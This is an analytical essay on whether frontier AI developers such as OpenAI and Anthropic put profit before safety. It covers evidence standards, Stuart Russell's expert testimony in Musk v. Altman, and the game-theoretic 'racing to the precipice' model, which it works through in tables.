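# Have AI companies put profit before safety? Claims about the industry, claims about one developer, and how they are assessed

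## Two different claims and the evidence each needs

Former employees, state officials, competitors and campaigners have often accused the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence of putting profit before safety. Most of these accusations are about OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The charge can mean that a company's leaders cared more about money than about safety, that they made the wrong choice in a particular decision, that they gave safety work too few people and too little computing power, or that somebody was harmed. It also leaves open whether the fault lies with one company or with a market that would push any company the same way.

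The companies at issue are frontier developers, which build the most capable general AI models, and their legal forms differ. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 that subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors and can replace them at any time. At the conversion the foundation held 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidential papers for a possible stock-market listing but had not settled on a date, as Wehner reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Under Anthropic's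 *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board (four of seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An entity that belongs to the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. By Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, a conventional for-profit corporation. Elon Musk's xAI merged with the rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July, as Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). SpaceX had gone public in June, according to Popa (2026) in *SpaceX-Tesla merger talk turns serious after the IPO*.

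### Four readings of the charge

Take an invented developer, Northmoor.

The claim that a company put profit before safety can be about motive, meaning why its decision-makers acted as they did. For example, Northmoor's chief executive cancels a month of testing to get a higher valuation before a funding round.

The charge that a company put profit before safety can be about a specific decision made at a known time. Suppose Northmoor's testers report that a new model gives usable help with attacks on hospital networks, and the release committee reads the result and launches the model on schedule.

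The charge may instead be about how a company allocates staff and time. Northmoor has 900 engineers on products and 11 on testing, and the testers get four days with each model. Eleven is what remained after each year's hiring, not a number anyone decided on.

Or it may be about an outcome: a Northmoor agent misroutes payments and a bank's customers lose their savings.

None of these implies any of the others. The chief executive may cancel the tests out of greed, and the model may still turn out to be harmless. A company may also cause a disaster despite being careful. The release committee may launch the new model despite the test result because its members think the test is faulty, or because the model fixes a worse flaw in the old one. Eleven testers may be enough, or there may be no more qualified people to hire.

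People still tend to infer intent from outcomes. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave people two versions of a story about a company chairman who approves a programme solely to make money. The chairman knows the programme will also affect the environment, but he doesn't care. According to Knobe's later summary, 82% of subjects said the chairman intentionally harmed the environment when the effect was harmful, but only 23% said he intentionally helped it when the effect was beneficial. In both versions he has the same motive and foresees the effect. A jury or newspaper reader judging a company's intent after learning of a death could be influenced in the same way.

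The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows how wrong it can be to infer a motive from pressure and harm. NASA was not seeking a profit, but there was schedule pressure, managers launched over engineers' objections, and seven people died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find misconduct because of the production pressure, the apparent rule-breaking and an official report that suggested "amoral, calculating managers", as she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. That phrase belongs to a standard model of corporate crime in which managers under competitive pressure break the law whenever the gain exceeds the penalty they expect, as Vaughan describes in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*. But she found from the records that actions she had taken for violations were consistent with NASA's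 own rules, she explains in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*. Her book on the case concluded that people had gradually come to treat signals of danger as normal, and that nobody had gambled with lives they understood to be at risk, according to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*.

People use "profit" loosely in this debate. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to company filings cited by Lévesque (2026) in *Public Good or Private Gain?*. For a company making a loss, "profit" usually means revenue, valuation or the ability to raise the next funding round. Such a company still faces at least two different pressures. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) separates the race for market dominance from a start-up's need to survive while it burns through cash, and argues that the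 two compound.

Leaders may also want to win for status, or because they believe the world is safer if a careful company is ahead. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), describes a Silicon Valley bubble whose members "really think" they are working for the good of humanity. Outsiders struggle to tell these motives apart because they usually lead to the same conduct. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that the business will otherwise lose to its rivals, which is both a commercial reason and a racing reason for speed.

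One way to distinguish a profit motive from a sincere belief that one's company should lead is to ask what would have changed the decision. A leader who wants money would slow down if that were more profitable, while one who sincerely believes in leading would continue even at a loss, and might stop only for a rival who seemed safer. The difference also affects which remedies would work, since removing investors from the board would not change a sincere belief.

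### The industry-wide claim and the firm-specific claim

The claim about the industry is that market and investor pressure works against safety at all AI companies. The claim about one developer is that a named company gave up safety for profit in its own decisions.

The industry-wide claim can be true whatever a company's leaders intend, because it is about the commercial pressure that revenue, investors and rivals put on their choices. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The same report describes a market failure: when someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the harm falls on the victim rather than the developer. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the risk of a race to the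 bottom, "whether deliberate or not".

The claim could be false, or true only in some cases. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it, all of them maximising profit. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The model provider, however, may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of its safety work. Frontier developers are often in the provider's position, so the result is only partly reassuring about them, but it does show that profit-seeking and safety need not conflict. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that competition does not always reduce safety, and that anyone who claims it does has to show the effect in the setting they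 are discussing.

Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose every developer loses customers when it delays a model, and Northmoor delays anyway and loses a tenth of its customers. In that case, only the industry-wide claim is true. Now suppose hospitals and banks pay a premium for well-tested models, so the market favours care, but Northmoor's chief executive skips the tests to collect a bonus tied to this quarter's sales. Then only the claim about Northmoor is true.

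The two claims can be hard to separate because market pressure acts only through people's decisions. A company that cuts testing because its rivals did has still cut testing. The firm-specific claim also requires that the company had a real alternative, that its decision-makers saw it, and that they chose profit instead.

Lévesque moves from the industry-wide claim to the firm-specific one without marking the change. She compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to see whether legal form affects conduct, and concludes that all three follow the market, "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". If this meant only that all three face commercial pressure, it would be the industry-wide claim. But "any" makes it a firm-specific claim about each company, and a single tension resolved the other way counts against it. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, gave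 a possible example when he testified in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI, reports the testimony in a September review and notes that the timing and the reasons remain unknown. How strongly this counts against Lévesque's claim depends on what the delays cost. A costly signal is an act that is evidence of a priority because it would be expensive for someone without that priority, and a week's delay to a minor model would be a weak one at best.

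### Evidence that separates the claims

If commercial pressure alone explains what a company did, other companies under the same pressure should have done much the same, so the obvious test is to compare the company with its peers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the same eight commitments, using 30 yes-or-no indicators. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple scored 13%, and the average was 53%. A spread that wide suggests that companies have a good deal of choice. On one commitment, protecting the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero, which looks more like the effect of a common cause.

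Neither inference is secure. Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Apple and OpenAI also don't face the same pressure. The six highest scorers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are competing intensely, so these scores don't support a crude version of the industry-wide claim that more competition means less safety.

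Comparing a firm with its own past avoids the problem that no two companies are alike. OpenAI's safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, provides for work with outside evaluators. Not For Private Gain point out that in a narrower document of May 2026, OpenAI wrote only that it "may solicit" outside input, and they read this as a retreat. But the older framework stayed in force, and OpenAI wrote the new document to comply with Californian and European law. A breach of the new document can bring penalties, which gives lawyers a reason to word it narrowly. A company's rivals and investors also change over time, so it is usually best to compare how the firm changed with how its peers changed over the same years.

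Evidence that a company broke its own commitments avoids the argument about how much safety is enough, because the company has already set the standard. The exact wording of the commitment still matters. OpenAI undertook to review its framework at least once a year, and by September 2026 Not For Private Gain counted 17 months without an update. But OpenAI had committed only to review the document and "potentially" update it, so an unchanged text does not prove a breach. Judging companies by their own commitments also favours those that promise little. And a breach can result from confusion as easily as from greed, although OpenAI is a special case. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the board of its public benefit corporation must consider only the mission on safety and security issues and may not consider stockholders' financial interests,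 so weighing those interests would itself be a breach.

The remaining evidence, and the most direct evidence of motive, is internal records showing that people considered a trade-off and made a decision. These records can implicate a company, but they can also clear it, as NASA's files cleared the agency in Vaughan's analysis. They are also the hardest evidence to get. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that AI companies do not have to disclose much about how they govern themselves. Most such records surface through leaks or discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents.

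### How much a piece of evidence should count

A likelihood ratio measures how well a piece of evidence distinguishes between two claims. It is the probability of the evidence if the first claim is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the odds of the first claim against the second by this ratio gives the new odds.

In an example with illustrative numbers, an observer starts with odds of 1 to 3, or a 25% probability, that the firm-specific claim about Northmoor is true. The rival explanation is industry pressure alone. The observer then learns that Northmoor has dissolved a safety team and that a memo shows an executive overriding a failed test to keep a launch date.

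| Evidence | Probability if the firm-specific claim is true | Probability under industry pressure alone | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolved safety team | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1 to 2 |
| Memo overriding a failed test | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 5 to 1 |

Although newsworthy, the dissolved team raises the probability only from 25% to 33%, because companies under ordinary pressure reorganise too. The memo raises it to 83% because innocent companies would almost never leave such a memo, even though most guilty companies, on these numbers, would not leave one.

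The calculation assumes that the two items are independent under either explanation. They may not be if the team that Northmoor dissolved was the one that ran the failed test, because both items may then come from a single quarrel. If, among companies that have dissolved such a team, the memo has a probability of 0.4 when the firm-specific claim is true and 0.1 under pressure alone, the ratio for the memo falls to 4 and the final odds to 2 to 1.

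The example also assumes that there are only two explanations. An honest belief that the test was broken fits neither, and anyone who finds it plausible should raise the 0.03 to allow for it. Raising it to 0.1 makes the final odds 3 to 2. The 0.4 for dissolved teams should come from peer comparison, by counting how often comparable companies dissolve theirs. A lawyer who has searched a million documents for the worst one will find something that looks bad at almost any company, so the probability of the memo under pressure alone should be the probability of finding such a memo after such a search.

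Failing to find a memo after a thorough search is also evidence, but it is weaker than finding one. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 to 0.97, which lowers the odds from 1:2 to about 1:2.8.

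## Stuart Russell's expert evidence in Musk v. Altman

In spring 2026 a federal court in Oakland, California, tried Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's witnesses included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI. He appeared as an expert witness, a person the court allows to give opinions because of special knowledge. His evidence was about the AI industry, although the case concerned only OpenAI.

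### The lawsuit and its outcome

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and put $38 million into it in its first years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left its board in 2018 and launched the competitor xAI in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its investor Microsoft.

Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. Such a trust arises when someone gives property for a stated public purpose, and whoever holds the property must use it for that purpose. Musk argued that he had funded a nonprofit to develop AI for everyone's benefit, and that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a business. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had no right to keep what they had gained, and accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He wanted up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit,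 the for-profit company unwound, and Altman and Brockman removed (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). OpenAI replied that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was suing because he could not control it.

Safety was only indirectly at issue. The court had to decide whether the founders' communications with Musk had created a charitable trust, and whether the later restructuring had violated it. The answers did not necessarily depend on the quality of OpenAI's safety programme. But according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, Musk's side argued in closing that OpenAI's founding charter required the company to prioritise AI safety and that its leaders had failed to do so.

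The trial began in late April. On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that they did not rule on the merits. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

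The deadline depended on what Musk had known and when. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports, for example, that Microsoft's lawyer confronted him with a September 2020 post in which he wrote that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk did not sue Microsoft until November 2024. A verdict based on dates is about equally likely whether or not OpenAI neglected safety, so it should not change anyone's view on that question.

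### The four opinions and the ruling on each

Russell's pretrial report gave four opinions. Two concern either the catastrophes that advanced AI might cause or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that equals or exceeds human ability at almost everything. OpenAI asked the judge to exclude all four opinions. She ruled on 25 March 2026 in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

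| Russell's opinion | Ruling |
|---|---|
| 1. AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Allowed |
| 2. Without investment and progress in understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction | Allowed |
| 3. AI companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI, despite the safety risks | Allowed |
| 4. If people do not adequately address the risks, they could become catastrophic | Excluded |

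Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert opinion in US federal courts. The witness must be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The side calling the witness must also show that four things are more likely than not:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
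- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the expert has applied those principles and methods reliably to the case.

The judge decides whether the evidence meets the standard for expert testimony, a gatekeeping role the Supreme Court described in Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993). Under Rule 403, the judge can also exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof.

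OpenAI relied on both rules. Its lawyers called Russell a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "dystopian" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. They also argued that worries about an AI race at the expense of safety were irrelevant to the case. The Midas Project, a campaign group that had criticised OpenAI's restructuring, accused the company of a double standard. It pointed out that Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and that OpenAI's own charter warns of a race in the late stages of AGI development without adequate safety precautions.

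Altman's signature is hard to reconcile with the word "alarmist", but he could believe in the risk and still think it did not belong in a dispute about a charity. The charter is a better reply, because if OpenAI named a race as a danger in its founding promises, evidence about what drives the race helps to show what those promises were for.

Gonzalez Rogers found Russell qualified to discuss AI's power, its risks and the incentives behind it, since he had studied the field for nearly fifty years. She also rejected the argument that his testimony was irrelevant. Russell had offered no opinion on OpenAI's specific safety practices, but she thought he could still help the jury decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. That seems right, though the standard is undemanding, because evidence that a company had an incentive to do something can help jurors decide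 whether it did.

OpenAI separately objected that the third opinion rested on "nothing more than Russell's say-so" and an anonymous news article. In response, the judge pointed to Russell's experience, including his work on AI safety policy and his part in founding the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. She cited an appeal court's decision that forty years in an industry had been a sufficient basis for an expert's testimony. She also pointed to the evidence of massive private investment in AI that Russell had cited in his report.

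Neither basis does much to show that companies neglect safety. Russell's experience as a computer scientist qualifies him to say what developers are trying to build and why they want to be first. He has less authority on how strongly lawsuits, regulators or worried customers push companies towards safety, which is at least as much a question for economists. The investment data show that investors expect large returns from AI, which gives companies a reason to pursue it, but the same investors may lose their money after an accident. The data also cover the whole industry, so they can't show that OpenAI behaved worse than Google or xAI.

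A quick reader could also misunderstand "despite the safety risks". The phrase can mean that companies have strong reasons to build AGI even though it is risky, or that they know about the risks and disregard them. Russell's evidence supports the first reading, which is about commercial pressure. The second is about motive and would need evidence of what particular people knew and decided.

The judge admitted Russell's opinion without endorsing it, so her ruling is not a judicial finding that AI companies race at the expense of safety. Her approach is clearer in another part of *Pretrial Order No. 2*, where she allowed testimony from Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, who attributed 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. She wrote that the issue was not whether she agreed with him but whether his methodology was unreliable or lacked sufficient facts. OpenAI's complaint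 that he had cherry-picked convenient factors concerned how much weight his testimony deserved, which was for jurors to assess.

### Why the fourth opinion was excluded

At a hearing on 13 March, OpenAI's lawyer objected to the numbers in Russell's fourth opinion. According to Local News Matters, the lawyer said Russell had put the existential risk from AGI at 1% to 3% a year over ten years without a scientific basis, and that jurors might start to fear for themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers answered that Russell was citing industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that a risk existed. Compounded over ten years, 1% to 3% a year is about 10% to 26%. That is close to estimates Russell had quoted from other people, so the disputed figure may have been those estimates restated as an annual rate.

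Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt the probabilities as his own. That made them harder to admit, because experts may not simply pass on what others have said out of court. They can rely on such material when others in their field reasonably would, but they are supposed to analyse it. Gonzalez Rogers also found that, to the extent that Russell's opinion relied on unsupported probabilities, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value.

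The words "to the extent" could be read in more than one way. On 30 April Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, wanted to show jurors a slide that mentioned a catastrophic event. He argued that the judge had barred only numerical estimates, as The Mendocino Voice reported. The judge disagreed and told him that Russell could say nothing about catastrophe or extinction. "It is a real risk," Molo said. She replied that she was sure he believed that, but that it was ironic that his client was developing the same technology.

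Excluding the fourth opinion probably made Musk's case somewhat less dramatic, but it removed little evidence of motive, because the size of a risk doesn't show why a company took it. It could matter how large OpenAI's leaders thought the risk was when they made a particular decision, but Russell's own estimate would not have shown that.

### The deposition and the testimony

Russell's own testimony from months earlier gave OpenAI's objections some support. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes several answers from his sworn pretrial deposition on 2 December 2025. A lawyer asked whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction from AGI. Russell said it was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. He said the economist Daron Acemoglu had given a figure of 25%, but he did not know where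 Acemoglu got it, except as a best guess. He also said that other leading experts and several chief executives gave estimates in the same range.

Russell's own argument was about how much risk people should accept. He thought humanity would consider a risk nearer to 1 in 100 million a year reasonable, and said that nothing he had heard from the executives suggested the actual risk was close to that. Even 1% a year, the bottom of the range OpenAI's lawyer attributed to him, would be a million times higher. The comparison doesn't require a precise estimate, because the true risk could be a thousand times smaller than the executives' guesses and still be far above his threshold. His argument supports more caution across the industry, including at nonprofit developers.

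The deposition comes closest to addressing motive when Russell describes his conversations with executives. He said he had talked to many people and that none had contradicted his view of the race. He singled out Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who he said shared his worries and had spoken of being in a race they "couldn't pull out of".

Russell took the stand on 4 May. The side that called him had 30 minutes to question him, and a live update from The Verge, *Individual vs. systemic risk* (2026), describes the first 20 as a generic overview of AI risks. He talked about algorithmic discrimination, chatbots that reinforce delusions, lost jobs and cyberattacks. OpenAI's lawyer objected several times, and got a reference to Mythos, an Anthropic model, struck from the record as outside the scope of Russell's evidence.

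Russell told the court that "whichever company develops AGI first would have a very big advantage", and that its lead would keep growing. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he described a "winner take all" struggle that was itself a threat to humanity. He also spoke of a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety". These statements are all about developers in general. The last is also a modest claim, because a company can face that tension and still choose safety.

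Cross-examination made plain that Russell had no opinion to offer on OpenAI's own safety practices. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) says he was not there to assess the company's internal safety policies or review its corporate documents in detail, and concludes that Musk still had to connect Russell's concerns to specific decisions or documents at OpenAI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial* similarly describes his role as providing background on AI and establishing that it is dangerous enough to worry about.

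Russell's evidence also made Musk's case harder, at least if the aim was to show that OpenAI's leaders were unusually greedy. The stronger the incentives Russell described, the more likely it is that any company in OpenAI's position would have raced, and the less can be inferred about OpenAI's leaders from the fact that it did. If, to use invented numbers, a greedy leadership would cut testing with a probability of 0.8 and an ordinary one with a probability of 0.2, evidence that testing was cut has a likelihood ratio of 4. If Russell persuades the jury that an ordinary leadership under this much pressure would cut testing with a probability of 0.6, the ratio falls to about 1.3. This problem affects the legal claim less, because someone who holds property in trust has to resist temptation however strong it is.

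Reports of Russell's fee differ. Ortutay and O'Brien reported $5,000 an hour. Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, reported the same rate and a total of roughly $250,000, about 20% of his annual earnings. A Verge update reprinted in AIChief's *We now have a very boring expert witness testifying to AI risks* put the rate at $4,000 an hour for the first 40 hours and $1,500 an hour after that.

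The payment was large on any of these figures, but it is a poor explanation for Russell's views. In March 2023, before Musk sued, he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. Parties normally pay their experts, and OpenAI had lined up three of its own. Lawyers choose experts whose known opinions suit the case, which is a better reason for caution than the payment. Russell's appearance for Musk therefore doesn't show how many AI researchers agree with him.

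### How an expert can form an opinion about motive

An expert who is asked why a company acted as it did could base an answer on the company's incentives, conversations with its executives, its documents or its conduct, and each of these supports a different kind of conclusion.

Incentives can show that a company's leaders had a motive. If Northmoor, the invented developer, earned $50 million for every week it launched ahead of a rival, its leaders had a reason to cut testing short, whether or not they did so. An expert who reasons only from incentives can describe that pressure and predict how companies tend to respond to it, but needs other evidence to say that Northmoor's leaders gave in.

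Conversations get closer to what decision-makers think, and Russell had unusual access to executives. If Hassabis told him that Google DeepMind could not leave the race, that is some evidence that a leading developer feels the pressure. It is weaker evidence of motive, because a chief executive would say the same thing whether he felt trapped or wanted to win and needed a respectable excuse. People may also stress their worries when they talk to a well-known safety researcher. If the statement is true, it counts against the charge that Google DeepMind freely chose profit, since the company had no real alternative. In any case, the statement came from the head of a competitor, not from OpenAI.

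Internal documents can be more specific. In 2017 Brockman wrote in a personal journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk's lawyers questioned him about the entry in court, where he also testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion. Wang reported that Brockman described his journal entries as expressions of frustration and not a concrete plan. The entry is good evidence that he thought about becoming rich, but it does not mention a safety test or a release date. Connecting the wish to a sacrifice of safety would require another document, or a decision that made sense only on financial grounds. An AI expert has no special skill in interpreting a diary, and jurors could judge Brockman's explanation for themselves.

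Technical knowledge is more useful for assessing conduct. An expert could testify that testing whether a model will help with attacks on hospital networks takes three weeks, that Northmoor allowed four days, and that other developers had allowed the full three weeks. Jurors can't work this out unaided. The testimony would establish that Northmoor departed from normal practice and that the departure mattered, but greed would be only one possible explanation, alongside haste, incompetence and an honest belief that the shorter test was enough. Russell's report did not use evidence of this kind about OpenAI.

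US courts often bar experts from inferring motive. In the much-cited ruling In re Rezulin Products Liability Litigation (2004), about a diabetes drug that its maker had withdrawn from sale, the plaintiffs wanted experts to testify about the company's motives and state of mind. Judge Lewis Kaplan, in New York, held that inferences about intent or motive lie outside the bounds of expert testimony. The reasoning follows from Rule 702. A doctor has specialised knowledge of the liver but not of what executives were thinking, and if the inference comes from emails and memos, jurors can draw it just as well themselves. Jurors may also defer to an expert with impressive credentials on a point where those credentials don't help.

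In 2009, in litigation over the osteoporosis drug Fosamax, another judge of the same court ruled that a former official of the US drug regulator could explain the regulations but could not testify about the manufacturer's knowledge, motives or intent.

Courts commonly take this approach, but it is not an absolute ban. In civil cases, the federal rules don't forbid an opinion merely because it addresses the question the jury must decide. There is also a reasonable objection to where courts draw the line, since some documents mean little without knowledge of the trade, and an expert who explains that no competent engineer would have accepted a certain test result has come close to giving an opinion about motive. But that expert has given jurors a fact they lacked, and they can accept it while rejecting the inference about motive. If the expert says only that the company was greedy, jurors can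 check the claim only against documents they already have.

Russell's third opinion was easy to admit as evidence because it described the incentives of companies and governments and did not say what Altman was thinking. This also limits what the opinion can prove about OpenAI.

### Musk's argument that profit makes safety impossible

Musk was less careful, testifying that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). When OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked what he knew about the company's safety protocols, Musk answered that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit. Savitt then asked about its "safety card", and Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?" The term is an informal name for the system card, the report a developer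 publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards.

Russell spoke of incentives and a tension, which implies that profit-seeking companies may be tempted to neglect safety. His evidence does not support Musk's stronger conclusion. Musk inferred a company's safety record from its legal form without examining the record. If Musk were right, we could learn nothing about a for-profit developer's safety from its system cards or safety teams, because its legal form would already determine the answer. The Challenger disaster shows that an organisation with no shareholders can also take fatal risks under pressure.

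Musk did not hold to the absolute version. He said he had accepted OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and 2021 because it capped investors' returns. Asked about this under cross-examination, he said it "depends on how high the cap is", and that with a very high cap OpenAI was really a for-profit. This position is more plausible, because a larger possible gain is a larger temptation. But it makes the danger a matter of degree, so assessing it requires examining the company's actual conduct.

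Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. The restructuring doesn't show which man is right, because leaders who wanted riches and leaders who wanted funds for a safe AI project would both have done it. How the company spent the money would be better evidence, for example whether spending on safety research grew along with spending on products.

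Musk admitted that xAI is a for-profit company. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes this as a problem for his case, because he was asking jurors to distrust OpenAI's profit motive while overlooking his own. Savitt asked him whether his worry about profit undermining safety also applied to xAI, and Musk agreed that it was an issue across the board, according to live updates by Lopatto and Robertson (2026).

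His answer was consistent, but it left no basis for claiming that profit-seeking set OpenAI apart. If the profit motive makes every AI company unsafe, then it makes xAI unsafe too, and OpenAI's pursuit of profit cannot show that its leaders behaved worse than others. Musk's hypocrisy, if that is what it was, would not make the general argument false, but it does affect how much weight to give his word. Gonzalez Rogers had allowed evidence about xAI partly for that reason, finding that Musk's credibility and possible financial incentives were directly at issue.

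Savitt used that opening to suggest that Musk worried about safety mainly when somebody else was in charge. Some evidence supported this. In 2016 Musk had written to associates that setting OpenAI up as a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because it had less sense of urgency than DeepMind. In February 2025 he and several for-profit investors had offered to buy OpenAI's assets. Musk said the email was speculation. The email is compatible with a real fear of AI, since he wanted a counterweight to Google and may have thought that it had to move fast to be effective. Altman could defend OpenAI's restructuring in much the same way.

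Musk could still argue that OpenAI was bound by what it had promised when it accepted donations as a charity, whereas xAI had never been a charity. That difference would be enough for a claim of breach of trust if he could prove the promise and had sued in time, but it would not show that OpenAI was less safe than xAI. The trial was poorly suited to comparing the companies' safety because the judge allowed limited questions about profit and nonprofit motives but excluded the safety details of specific products.

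## Race models and the lawsuit against five AI developers

Russell told the court in Musk v. Altman that companies have strong incentives to reach AGI first. An incentive alone doesn't explain why people who fear a disaster would risk causing one, but game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers an explanation. This is the strongest form of the industry-wide claim because it applies even if every company's leaders mean well.

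### How careful teams end up taking risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

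Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and both start at s = 1.

| Step | Stronger team (c = 0.6) | Weaker team (c = 0.5) | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take full precautions | s = 1, score −0.4 | s = 1, score −0.5 | Stronger | 0% |
| Weaker team cuts safety | s = 1, score −0.4 | s = 0.8, score −0.3 | Weaker | 20% |
| Stronger team answers | s = 0.85, score −0.25 | s = 0.8, score −0.3 | Stronger | 15% |

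Whether these cuts make sense depends on what each team wants. In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity can come from greed, since a company may lose its market to a successful rival, or from the expectation that the rival will misuse the technology.

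The stronger team would overtake even without enmity. Once the weaker team has cut its precautions to 0.8 and taken the lead, the chance of disaster is 20%, and the stronger team lowers it to 15% by overtaking, so a team that cared only about avoiding disaster would do the same. The weaker team needs some enmity to cut its precautions. It gets 1 − e if it keeps full precautions and loses, and 0.8 if it cuts them and wins, so it gains by cutting only if e is above 0.2.

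The race can continue past 15%. The weaker team can cut its safety to 0.7 and lead again, the stronger can answer with 0.75, and so on until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither team can gain by changing its choice alone. Because the leader has an advantage of 0.1, the weaker team must be slightly more than 0.1 less safe to overtake. If the leader's safety is s and enmity is e, overtaking is worth about s − 0.1 to the weaker team, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore stops being worthwhile once s falls to 0.1/e. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader ends up with a safety of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 1, the chance is 90%. If enmity is 0.1 or less, neither team cuts safety at all.

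These teams race even though they suffer fully from any disaster they cause, which gives them more reason to be careful than a real company whose accidents mostly hurt other people.

The same formula can help judge a single company. A large enough lead removes the pressure to cut precautions. At an enmity of 0.5, for example, a leader ahead by 0.5 can take full precautions. The race may explain why Northmoor skips tests when its nearest rival is a week behind, but it is a poor excuse if Northmoor knows that the rival is a year behind.

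Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. The table shows the results of their formulas for teams with maximum enmity whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 2.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 33% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 50% |
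| Everybody's capability | 42% | 53% |

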